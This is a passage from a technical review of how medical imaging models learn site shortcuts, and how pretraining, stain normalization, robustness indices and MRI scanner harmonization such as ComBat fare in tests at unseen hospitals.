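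The algorithms can also help when a cue is strong and its strength varies widely between the training sites. In one of the intensive-care experiments, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the patients' weights. They linked the noise to death, more strongly in some training regions than in others, and reversed the link in the test region. When the link's strength differed moderately between training regions, ERM had an AUC of 0.388 and RVP 0.418. When it differed more, ERM reached 0.556 and RVP 0.655. A network that was never given the added noise had an AUC of about 0.87, so in the second case RVP recovered only about a third of what ERM had lost.

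When the new hospital resembles the training hospitals, a strong penalty can reduce performance. On the unaltered intensive-care data, ordinary training (ERM) did as well in the test region as a model trained on data from that region, and raising the penalty only lowered the score.

### Pretraining as another route

Developers can also train a network on a large and varied collection of unlabelled images, then fine-tune it on a small labelled set. To learn from unlabelled scans, the network might fill in hidden parts of them or recognise two versions of the same scan. This stage uses no disease labels, so the network can't learn that one hospital has more sick patients than another, although it can still learn to recognise the hospital.

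The FOMO25 challenge tested this approach on brain MRI in 2025. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) describes 19 pretrained models from 16 teams. In the main track, teams could pretrain only on a public set of 60,529 scans from 11,187 people. They then fine-tuned their models on scans from 21 Indian patients to detect infarcts (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply), 23 Indian patients to outline meningiomas (tumours of the brain's lining), and 200 people from Boston to estimate age. The organizers tested every model on private scans from several Danish hospitals.

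They also trained ordinary networks without pretraining, some on the same small Indian and American datasets and others on 25 to 200 Danish cases per task.

| Task | No pretraining, same small dataset | No pretraining, Danish scans | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct, AUC | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Meningioma, Dice (0 to 1) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Age, average error in years | 16.8 | 13.1 | 11.0 |

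The best pretrained models outperformed networks trained on Danish scans when tested in Denmark, while none of the domain generalization algorithms outperformed locally trained networks on PadChest. Overall, 16 of the 19 models ranked above the network trained on the same small dataset.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining. The last column shows the best of ten entries for each task, and a different team won each one. The networks without pretraining had very few patients to learn from, whereas the PadChest model had tens of thousands of images. The scores are also too low for clinical use, since a Dice score of 0.26 means most of the outline is wrong.

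More data and larger networks didn't reliably help. In a second track, teams could pretrain on any data, but overall none of their models significantly outperformed the networks trained on Danish scans. One team used more than a million scans and had an AUC of 0.59 for infarcts.

Munk and colleagues compared pretraining with ordinary training, not with GroupDRO or CORAL, and did not test whether the models used site cues. Haynes and colleagues found that earlier training on chest radiographs helped COVID-19 detectors at outside hospitals, but pathology foundation models still gave worse results when hospital and tissue class were strongly linked in the fine-tuning data. *Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization* (2026), on retinal images, also describes models pretrained on images and text as brittle when a new clinic differs from the training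 data. A pretrained network has less to learn from a small labelled set, but it can still learn the shortcut during fine-tuning if hospital and disease are linked in that set.

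## Stain normalization of tissue slides

Stain normalization changes the colours of every tissue slide to match a common standard before a network processes the slide. Colour is the most visible part of a slide's site signature, and developers can adjust it without disease labels. Networks can still identify the hospital after normalization, but in a recent test normalization improved tumour detection at a hospital that had supplied no training slides.

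### Why laboratories' slides differ

To make a slide, a laboratory preserves the tissue in a fixative such as formalin, sets it in wax and cuts it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. The slices are almost transparent, so the laboratory stains them, usually with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification.

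Laboratories use different dye recipes and staining times, and scanners reproduce colours differently. These effects can be compared using the public PLISM collection, which contains the same 46 types of human tissue stained by 13 protocols and scanned on seven slide scanners. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, measured 11 of the protocols. The difference between the two dyes' colours depended more on the staining protocol than on the scanner, but staining strength varied slightly more between scanners than between protocols. Buying a new scanner can therefore change the colour signature of a hospital's slide images, even if its laboratory keeps the same dyes.

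The scanner also affects the features that foundation models compute. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted the features that one such model, Phikon-v2, computed for slides from five Dutch hospitals. Slides from the three hospitals that used the same scanner formed a single cluster, and slides from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed their own clusters.

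### The Reinhard method

Erik Reinhard and colleagues published the simpler of the two standard methods in 2001. The software converts each pixel from red, green and blue into three other values: lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. It then gives each of the three the same mean and spread as on a chosen standard image:

new value = target mean + (old value − slide mean) × (target SD / slide SD)

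Suppose a pixel has a lightness of 60 on a slide with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation (SD) of 10. If the standard image has a mean of 65 and an SD of 15, the new lightness is 65 + (60 − 70) × (15 / 10), or 50.

The Reinhard method shifts slides to the same average colour, but a slide's average colour depends on the tissue as well as the dyes. A slide packed with tumour nuclei is bluer than a healthy one from the same laboratory, and the method removes part of that real difference.

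### The Macenko method

The method that Marc Macenko and colleagues published in 2009 adjusts the two dyes separately. Each dye absorbs a share of the light that passes through it, so the effects of two dyes on brightness multiply. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum. If I is a pixel's brightness in one colour channel, from 0 to 255, its optical density (OD) is:

OD = −log(I / 255)

Each pixel has three densities, for red, green and blue, and together they are approximately:

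OD = a × H + b × E

The stain directions H and E are each a list of three numbers that describe how strongly hematoxylin and eosin, respectively, absorb red, green and blue light. The amounts of the two dyes in the pixel are a and b. The steps below follow the version that Schoenpflug and colleagues describe, using invented numbers for a purple pixel with red, green and blue values of 133, 81 and 140.

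1. Convert the pixel to optical density, which gives (0.65, 1.15, 0.60).
2. Find the slide's two stain directions. Any mixture of two dyes lies on a plane, so the software finds the plane that best fits the slide's pixels, leaving out extreme ones, and looks for the two pure dyes near the edges of the cloud of pixels. Suppose H is (0.6, 0.7, 0.4) and E is (0.1, 0.9, 0.4).
3. Solve for the amounts of dye. Here a is 1.0 and b is 0.5, because 1.0 × H + 0.5 × E gives the densities in step 1.
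4. Rescale the amounts. The 95th percentile, which represents strongly stained tissue, is 2.0 for hematoxylin and 1.0 for eosin on this slide, and 1.0 and 1.2 on the standard. The new a is therefore 1.0 × 1.0/2.0, or 0.5, and the new b is 0.5 × 1.2/1.0, or 0.6.
5. Recombine the amounts with the standard's own stain directions, say (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). The densities become (0.47, 0.84, 0.44).
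6. Convert back to brightness with 255 × exp(−OD). The pixel is now (159, 110, 164), a paler purple.

Blood and some other colours fit neither dye. In rare cases, Schoenpflug and colleagues had to adjust the selection of image patches by hand until the stain directions matched the look of the slide. Both methods change only colour, so they leave differences between laboratories in slice thickness, focus and image compression.

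### Varying the colours instead

In stain augmentation, the developer changes the slides' colours at random during training instead of making all the slides look alike. One way is to split each image into its two dyes and multiply the amount of each by a random factor. Ebbert and Della Corte changed the amounts by up to 20% when they tested foundation models for sensitivity to staining.

A hospital that installs a model trained with normalization has to normalize every new slide too. A model trained with augmentation doesn't require this, but the random colour changes used in training need to cover the colours that the hospital's laboratory produces. Some developers use both, as Kim, Li and colleagues (2024) do in *Stain SAN*.

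Stain normalization and stain augmentation date from when most developers trained the whole network themselves. Many now take a pretrained foundation model and train only a small classifier on its features. Schoenpflug and colleagues point out that normalizing or augmenting the slides at that stage has less influence because the features are already fixed.

### The hospital remains recognisable

In 2024, Kömen and colleagues tested whether Reinhard and Macenko normalization prevents nine foundation models from encoding which hospital a slide came from. They used lung cancer slides from five sources with similar patients, and lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. With the original colours, a linear classifier using a model's features identified the source of the lung slides more than 90% of the time for most models, against 20% by chance. After normalization, it was still right more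 than 80% of the time. For the two Dutch hospitals, accuracy was almost perfect before normalization and still above 97% for most models afterwards.

Howard and colleagues had found much the same in networks they trained themselves, with an average AUC for site recognition above 0.85 after normalization. Normalization therefore does not remove the site signature, though it does weaken it. Classifiers that label an image by its closest neighbours lost more accuracy than the linear classifier did, and Kömen and colleagues infer that normalization removes the most prominent traces of the hospital and leaves subtler ones.

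### Accuracy at a hospital left out of training

Normalization can help a model do better at a new hospital even if the model's features reveal where the slides came from, because it brings unfamiliar colours closer to those the model was trained on. In *SemaNorm*, Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small network from scratch on Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour patches from five Dutch hospitals. Like Koh and colleagues, they chose settings on the fourth hospital and tested on the fifth. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets. The last column shows the share of cell nuclei in a separate set of bowel tissue images that software could match before and after normalization.

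| Normalization | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital (test) | Nuclei matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 (1.8) | 78.1 (2.1) | |
| Reinhard | 84.7 (1.2) | 83.2 (1.8) | 84% |
| Macenko | 86.8 (1.2) | 85.7 (1.4) | 88% |
| SemaNorm | 92.8 (1.2) | 91.6 (1.3) | 94% |

All three methods improved diagnosis at the unseen hospital by more than the variation between runs would explain. The difference between Macenko and Reinhard could be due to chance.

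SemaNorm is a small network that Chattoraj and colleagues trained to undo strong random changes of colour. Two penalties discourage it from altering the tissue. One compares the features that a foundation model computes before and after, and the other compares maps of the nuclei. When trained without the random colour changes, SemaNorm learned to leave images almost as they were, and accuracy at the fifth hospital dropped to 75.0%. With only one of the penalties, accuracy was about 89%, still higher than with Macenko.

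This external test is narrow because the fifth hospital supplied only ten slides and Chattoraj and colleagues deliberately chose a type of network that is sensitive to staining. As in earlier tests on these balanced patches, the gain comes from better handling of unfamiliar colours, not from breaking a link between hospital and disease. The researchers didn't measure whether the hospital was still recognisable after SemaNorm or compare SemaNorm with stain augmentation methods such as CASA.

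### Measuring robustness from a model's features

Most recent work on foundation models measures something other than diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index, which asks whether images with similar features come from the same kind of cancer or from the same medical centre. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

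with both counts summed over all images. Above 1, the cancer type has more influence than the centre on which images the model treats as similar.

Of the ten models De Jong and colleagues tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the neighbours responsible for wrong diagnoses would have come from the same centre as the misdiagnosed image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

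A neighbour that shares both cancer type and centre counts on both sides of this ratio, although it doesn't show which of the two made the images similar. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, left such neighbours out of the index in their PathoROB benchmark:

PathoROB index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours of the same class from other centres, and OS is the number of neighbours of other classes from the same centre. Suppose that of 50 neighbours, 20 share both class and centre, 10 share only the class and 20 share only the centre. The original index is 30/40, or 0.75, and the newer PathoROB index is 10/30, or 0.33. The PathoROB index runs from 0 to 1 with a balance point of 0.5, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

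The PathoROB benchmark covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. None of the 20 models that Kömen and colleagues tested was fully robust, and they traced serious diagnostic errors to this lack of robustness. Ebbert and Della Corte reported that models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69.

The team also tried to repair the models without retraining them, by normalizing the stains in the images and applying batch correction to the features, as ComBat does. Choosing a more robust model and applying such corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors, but even with both corrections, the models still lost some performance between centres. A new hospital would usually have to supply a sample of its own slides before using batch correction, because the method has to estimate how that hospital's features differ.

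### What a better index predicts

Grisi and colleagues found a practical fault in the PathoROB index. On the Dutch lymph node slides, only 10% to 46% of the patches, depending on the model, had any neighbour that counted towards the score, so different models were in effect tested on different patches. Their replacement, CRoMa, gives every patch a score:

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five most similar patches of the same class from other centres, and d_OS is the average distance to the five most similar patches of another class from the same centre. If these distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative score means that similarity between patches depends more on the centre than on the tissue class.

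On the lymph node slides, 13 of 20 models had a positive median score. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies in which centre and scanner outweighed biology regardless of the amount of training data, but that finding now looks too pessimistic. Virchow2 was one of the two best models, with a median of 0.20, but 13% of its patches still scored zero or below, compared with 99% for Hibou-L, the worst model.

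A nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the centre with a balanced accuracy above 0.9 even in the most robust models, but the models in which this was easiest were nearly always the least robust. This seems to contradict the 2024 result of Kömen and colleagues, in which the hospital was easier to identify in newer models, yet those models were slightly more robust. The likely explanation is that a linear classifier can detect faint traces of the hospital, while a nearest-neighbour classifier responds mainly to whatever dominates the features.

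Grisi and colleagues then trained classifiers on data in which centre and tissue class were linked. Models with higher CRoMa scores lost less accuracy. Across three datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on images from the training centres but 0.64 to 0.85 on those from held-out centres. The PathoROB index predicted the losses at the training centres about as well. Either measure is therefore a reasonable guide to which models are prone to site shortcuts, but a weaker guide to how they will perform at a new hospital.

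Neither measures how well a model diagnoses. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven foundation models on grading prostate cancer, training on eight slides and testing on a ninth. Virchow2, the only model with an original index above 1, tied for the lowest accuracy at 47.2%. HistoEncoder had the highest, 59.7%, although its features revealed most clearly which slide a patch came from. Nine slides from one hospital are weak evidence for ranking the models, but they show that a model whose features reveal less about the source slide can still be less accurate.

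### Fine-tuning foundation models

Two teams tried in 2026 to make the foundation models themselves less sensitive to stains and scanners. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and released two, but did not publish the details of their method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open method called SPECTRA. It uses PLISM, a dataset that shows the same piece of tissue in many stains and on many scanners. Training makes the features of the same spot under two conditions more similar, and the features of different spots less similar. The number of parameters it changes is less than 5% of the number in the model.

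The table shows the PathoROB index for five models that both teams fine-tuned. The last column gives the average AUC over 38 classification tasks on CPTAC, a public collection of tumour slides, before and after SPECTRA.

| Model | Index, original | Index, Filiot and colleagues | Index, SPECTRA | AUC on CPTAC, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.649, 0.687 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.664, 0.690 |
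| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.675, 0.698 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.673, 0.690 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.679, 0.688 |

The index rose a lot, while the AUC rose slightly. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% improvement in performance, based on the models' rankings. The models' average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

The gains in the index carry over to new centres. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned Phikon-v2 without images from any of the five Dutch hospitals, yet afterwards its features for those hospitals' slides separated tumour from normal tissue and no longer clustered by hospital. The SPECTRA team used the PathoROB index to choose which version of each model to keep, so the team's own index scores are somewhat too favourable.

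Neither study shows better diagnosis at unseen centres. The SPECTRA team says its evidence concerns the consistency of features and the performance of simple classifiers, not diagnostic accuracy. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure how well a model maintains its performance on a specific task at a new site. SPECTRA also worsened calibration for four of seven models. On one set of tasks built from TCGA slides, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The fine-tuned models may have stopped using site shortcuts on those tasks, or they may have lost useful information about the tissue. Testing at an outside hospital could help distinguish between these explanations.

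In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) similarly report fewer traces of the source dataset after training a small add-on with strong augmentation. Of the 2026 remedies described here, only SemaNorm has direct evidence of better diagnosis at a hospital left out of training, and that evidence comes from a small conventional network, not a foundation model.

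Foundation models may also need less correction than older networks. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models with older networks under eleven realistic image changes. The foundation models were consistently more robust, and medium-sized ones did as well as larger ones or better. On an easy task, they may need no correction at all. In *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, most models detected colorectal tumours almost perfectly even when the test slides came from a source held out of training. Showing that a stain correction works therefore requires a harder task.

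### Testing a model with simulated stains

Schoenpflug and colleagues developed a test that a hospital can run on a finished model. The tester chooses staining conditions from PLISM, measures the stain directions and strengths of each test slide, and uses the Macenko steps to recolour the slide to each condition. The tissue and the diagnosis stay the same, so any change in the model's score comes from the colours.

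They tried it on 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair fault that affects how doctors treat bowel cancer. They had trained 300 of the models on TCGA slides, and the other six were already public. The test slides came from 738 patients in a separate collection, SurGen. They simulated weak and strong staining, and dyes with similar and distinct colours.

The gap between a model's best and worst AUC across the original and simulated colours ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. Models with a higher AUC on the original slides tended to vary less, but the correlation was only −0.28, so a good score on one laboratory's slides is a poor guide to how well a model will perform on another's. Schoenpflug and colleagues suggest looking for models with an AUC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03.

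The test is less suitable for judging stain normalization itself. It makes the kind of change to the slides that Macenko normalization reverses, so a model that applies that method first would pass almost automatically, even if it failed on real slides that another laboratory had cut thicker or scanned less sharply.

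## Scanner harmonization in MRI, CT and radiographs

Radiology scanners leave signatures in their images, much as staining laboratories do on tissue slides. Harmonization adjusts the images, or measurements taken from them, to make data from different scanners more alike. It can make it much harder to identify the scanner from the data, but the few tests at unseen sites show mixed results for prediction, and hardly any of them concern disease.

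### What differs between scanners

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to draw a signal from the body. The brightness of an MRI scan has no fixed unit, so the same brain can look brighter on one scanner than on another. Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025), in *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, list the sources of variation, including the scanner's maker, the magnet's field strength (0.55 to 7 tesla), the receiver coils, the timing of the pulses, and the software that reconstructs an image from the raw signal. Scanners from different makers can give different signals even with identical settings, because each maker programs the pulses differently.

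Computed tomography (CT) measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays on a scale fixed by water and air, so brightness is easier to compare across scanners than in MRI. But the reconstruction filter makes a CT scan smoother or sharper, and slice thickness and radiation dose change the noise. On radiographs, the detector's software adjusts contrast and edges before the image is displayed. Most harmonization research concerns brain MRI, so there is less evidence for CT and radiographs.

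The simplest remedy is intensity standardisation, which either gives every scan the same mean and spread of brightness or matches each scan's whole brightness distribution to that of a reference scan. Large bright lesions can distort the match.

Standardising brain scans doesn't remove all the differences between scanners. In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) used scans of 296 people from each of two British studies, matched for age and sex. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with similar settings. After the researchers removed the skull, corrected the brightness and aligned the brains, a classifier still identified which study a scan came from 97% of the time. When it used grey matter maps instead of brightness, its accuracy was 80% to 97%, depending on the software and the alignment.

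The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise a person's sex. Accuracy was 82.6% when both studies had equal numbers of men and women, and 94.6% when all the women came from one study and all the men from the other. Classifiers trained on one study and tested on the other were about three percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained on the study used for testing. When they stretched all the brains to a common size, which removed an important sign of sex, the gaps grew to 7 and 16 points.

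### ComBat

ComBat adjusts measurements taken from the images, such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer, the cortex. Geneticists developed it in 2007 for gene activity data. Fortin, Cullen and colleagues (2018), in *Harmonization of cortical thickness measurements across scanners and sites*, applied it to 98 brain regions on 11 scanners. For each region, the model is:

y = α + Xβ + γ + δ × ε

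Here y is one person's measurement, α the overall average and Xβ the expected effect of characteristics such as age and sex. The site shift γ moves all of a site's measurements up or down, and the site scale δ stretches or shrinks their spread. What remains, ε, is the person's own deviation. ComBat estimates these quantities and then removes the shift and scale:

harmonized y = (y − α − Xβ − γ) / δ + α + Xβ

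Suppose two hospitals each scan 36 people with the same mix of ages and sexes. The average thickness of one region across both hospitals is 2.50 mm, and the typical standard deviation (SD) within a hospital is 0.20 mm.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Average thickness | 2.70 mm | 2.30 mm |
| SD | 0.15 mm | 0.24 mm |
| Site shift γ | +0.20 mm | −0.20 mm |
| Site scale δ | 0.75 | 1.2 |
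| Person one SD above the hospital's average | 2.85 mm | 2.54 mm |
| The same person after harmonization | 2.70 mm | 2.70 mm |

With few people per site, a shift estimated from one region is unreliable. ComBat therefore pools information across regions, a method called empirical Bayes. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, give the formula for the pooled shift γ*:

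γ* = (n × τ² × γ̂ + δ² × μ) / (n × τ² + δ²)

In this formula, n is the number of people at the site, γ̂ is the shift estimated from that region alone, and μ and τ² are the mean and variance of the site's shifts across all regions. All shifts are in units of the typical SD, so hospital B's shift of −0.20 mm is −1.0.

If B's shifts average −0.6 over all regions, with a variance of 0.04, then n × τ² is 36 × 0.04, or 1.44, which equals δ². The region's own estimate and the average over all regions therefore get equal weight, and the pooled shift is −0.8, or −0.16 mm. This puts the person at B at 2.67 mm instead of 2.70 mm. With only four people at B, the region's own estimate would get 10% of the weight. ComBat pools the scales in a similar way and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

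ComBat assumes that age has the same effect at every site. When Jodoin and colleagues changed that effect in a copy of real data, ComBat no longer aligned the two groups properly.

### Leaks into the test, and lost or invented disease

Many teams harmonize all their data before splitting it, so the test patients influence the corrections applied in training. *Multi-Site Classification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Using Spatially Constrained ICA* describes running ComBat on all 996 people before cross-validation. *Early detection of Alzheimer's disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning* instead reports estimating the corrections from the training data alone and then applying them to the test data.

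That precaution doesn't help when site and disease are linked. Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners, and dementia thins a brain region by 0.20 mm. One hospital has 100 patients and 10 healthy people, and the other has 10 patients and 100 healthy people. The average thickness at the two hospitals differs by 0.16 mm because of the disease. If ComBat is run without the diagnoses, it removes this difference as a scanner effect. Ignoring pooling, the difference between all patients and all healthy people shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07 mm.

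Researchers often avoid this by including the diagnosis in Xβ. ComBat then has to separate the effect of disease from that of the site, which it can do only by comparing patients with healthy people within each hospital, where one group has just ten members. If those few people differ by chance, ComBat can shift the hospitals' averages so that the same difference appears between patients and healthy people across all 220, even if the disease has no effect.

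Each test person's harmonized value also depends on their diagnosis. At hospital B in the earlier example, δ is 1.2, so labelling someone as a patient shifts their harmonized value by one-sixth of the estimated disease effect (1 − 1/1.2). Two people with identical scans but different labels would therefore get different values. In practice, a new patient's label isn't known in advance.

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured these effects on real MRI data. They predicted age in healthy people and distinguished people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment from controls in two groups like those in the dementia example. They repeated both tasks on data in which site and target were not linked.

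| Harmonization | Age error in years, linked | Age error in years, not linked | Dementia AUC, linked | Dementia AUC, not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Fitted on everyone, with labels | 3.8 | 6.0 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Fitted on training data, test labels used to apply it | 4.3 | 6.2 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Fitted on training data, no labels | 15.9 | 6.0 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.1 | 6.3 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

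Without labels, ComBat removed nearly all the information about age, and the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. None of the methods helped much when there was no link.

Nieto and colleagues' own remedy, PrettYharmonize, harmonizes each test person's data once for every possible label. A second model then combines the resulting predictions, so the method never needs the true label. The researchers consider its results on the linked data encouraging, but the method may have achieved them by recognizing the site. In the age experiment, each of the four studies covered a different age range, from 19–26 to 61–79. Guessing the average age in each person's study would give an error of about 3.5 years, lower than the error of any method in the table. All the tests used people from the training sites, so they don't show what would happen at a new hospital.

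### The first scans from a new hospital

ComBat can't adjust a scan from a new hospital until it has enough scans from there to estimate the shift and scale. Jodoin and colleagues propose aligning each new site separately with a fixed reference group, in their case 441 healthy adults. This leaves the corrections for earlier sites unchanged. In their experiments, 16 to 32 people from the new site gave reasonable results if their ages spanned about 40 years or more.

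The people used to fit ComBat also have to be healthy. When Jodoin and colleagues included patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, ComBat shifted the patients' measurements into the normal range. A hospital therefore needs to know who is healthy before it can harmonize its scans, and many hospitals rarely scan healthy people.

In *Evaluating Transferability of ComBat Harmonization of Diffusion Tensor Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data*, Fitzgerald and Talavage (2025) used scans of 314 adolescents to study whether corrections estimated on a fixed group can be reused for later patients. Reuse avoids refitting ComBat for every patient, but someone still has to estimate the correction for each scanner.

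*Neuroharmony* describes a tool for harmonizing single scans from scanners that were not in its training data. The tool is a model, trained on 15,026 scans, that predicts ComBat's correction from measures of image quality. The paper reports less scanner-related bias in unseen scans, but that is not evidence of better diagnosis.

### Translating images between scanners

Image translation changes a scan to look as if another scanner had made it. Early versions used pairs of competing networks, one generating images and the other classifying images as real or generated. Newer ones separate a scan's anatomy from its style, then combine the anatomy with the target scanner's style. Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour warn that such networks can add or remove subtle biological details in ways that are hard to detect.

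Researchers can check whether harmonization preserves anatomy by using travelling subjects, volunteers whom several sites scan in turn. *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (2026) tests HACA3+, an image translator, on travelling subjects from a collection not used in training. HACA3+ made each subject's scans from different sites more alike than its predecessor, HACA3, did. This suggests that HACA3+ preserves anatomy, but a test on volunteers can't show whether it preserves signs of disease.

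Some studies also test whether harmonization improves prediction. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) trained a model to estimate age at two sites and tested it at a third. Translating the third site's scans into the style of one of the training sites significantly improved the estimates, even though the translator had not been trained on scans from the third site. *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement* reports that its method reduced the error in age estimates from 4.08 to 2.81 years, while three competing methods had errors of 3.17 to 3.29 years.

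Developers often judge translation by training a classifier to recognise the site from raw scans and then running it on the translated ones. Islam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, tested this check on 1,112 scans from 17 sites. On scans translated by HACA3, the original classifier scored 0.25, but one trained on the translated scans scored 0.75. A third classifier, which used only the distribution of brightness in the translated scans, scored 0.71. Blurring the raw scans also reduced the original classifier to chance. A low score may therefore mean only that the scans differ from those the classifier was trained on, so developers have to retrain it on the translated scans.

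### Networks trained to forget the scanner

In *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021) trained a network to predict age and an adversary to recognise the scanner from the network's features. They adjusted the features until the adversary gave every scanner the same probability. With three datasets, scanner recognition accuracy fell from 96% to 34%, compared with 33% expected by chance.

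They also trained on two of the datasets at a time and used the third as an external test. The table gives the average age error in years on the dataset left out.

| Dataset left out | Ordinary training | Datasets weighted equally | Forgetting the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |
| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Whitehall | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because the forgetting network also weighted the datasets equally. Forgetting the scanner reduced the error on UK Biobank by 1.2 years but made little difference on the other two datasets. The UK Biobank result is surprisingly good, since a network trained on UK Biobank itself had an error of 3.25 years.

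For datasets in which age and scanner are linked, Dinsdale and colleagues suggest training the adversary only on people in the age range that the scanners share, so that the network keeps what it has learned about age. If a disease is linked to scanner, that could mean training the adversary only on healthy people.

### Tests at unseen sites in 2026

The largest recent test gives little support for removing scanner information afterwards. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) extracted features from 4,167 brain scans in 17 public datasets, using eight methods that included four foundation models. A simple classifier could identify the source dataset from these features with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.95, where chance is 0.06.

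They then trained classifiers to recognise the type of MRI scan, such as T1 or T2, which show tissues with different contrast. Balanced accuracy was 0.84 to 0.97 within a dataset but 0.44 to 0.72 on a dataset left out of training. The researchers tried four methods of removing dataset information, including CORAL and adversarial training. None of the 32 combinations of method and features significantly improved accuracy on the unseen datasets, and seven significantly lowered it.

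Luu and Tuchinov found that the feature differences between scan types vary by dataset. For example, going from T1 to T2 might raise the first feature in one dataset and the second feature in another. A classifier trained on the first dataset would then use the wrong feature in the second, and shifting or rescaling the second dataset wouldn't help. Removing whatever distinguishes the datasets also removes part of the difference between scan types.

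Alignment could help where a shift was part of the problem. For recognising a person's sex, CORAL raised balanced accuracy with simple image statistics from 0.51 to 0.65, but did not significantly improve it with any of the networks' features. CORAL also needed unlabelled scans from the new dataset.

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, ran a similar test on scans from an autism study. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier scored 0.95 at naming the site even when Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 by 12 by 12 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). When the site was predicted from a foundation model's features, ComBat reduced the score from 0.94 to 0. But balanced accuracy for predicting sex at sites left out of training rose only from 0.580 to 0.616, even though Rahbar had also given ComBat the variable to be predicted. The increase was not significant.

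Rahbar suggests that the features contained too little clinical information for harmonization to help. That can't explain Luu and Tuchinov's result, because their features identified the scan type well within each dataset.

Removing site information can also make a model much less accurate at unseen sites. When Rahbar deleted the directions that identify the site from every stage of a network that outlines brain structures, the network's overlap with the reference outlines at unseen sites fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Deleting the same number of random directions left the overlap at 0.83.

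Most of these experiments predict age, sex or scan type because many datasets include those labels. *Beyond Radiomics Alone* reports a test of models that classify prostate cancer from MRI in an outside group of patients. The best model without ComBat had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.722, and two models with ComBat scored 0.714 and 0.676. This measure summarises the share of flagged cases that are correct as the model finds more of the true ones. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*, a review that also covers CT, recommends testing each model with and without harmonization.

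## Reading the result when an external test misleads

A model can score well at an outside hospital because its shortcut works there too, or because its developers had trained it on that hospital's images. It can also score badly for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Anyone judging a correction has to rule out these explanations before concluding that it worked or failed.

### Cues that every hospital shares

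Chest drains are the best-studied cue of this kind. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues reviewed the mistakes of a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH radiographs. Many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it missed were in patients without a drain. A radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain, 0.77 without one and 0.87 overall.

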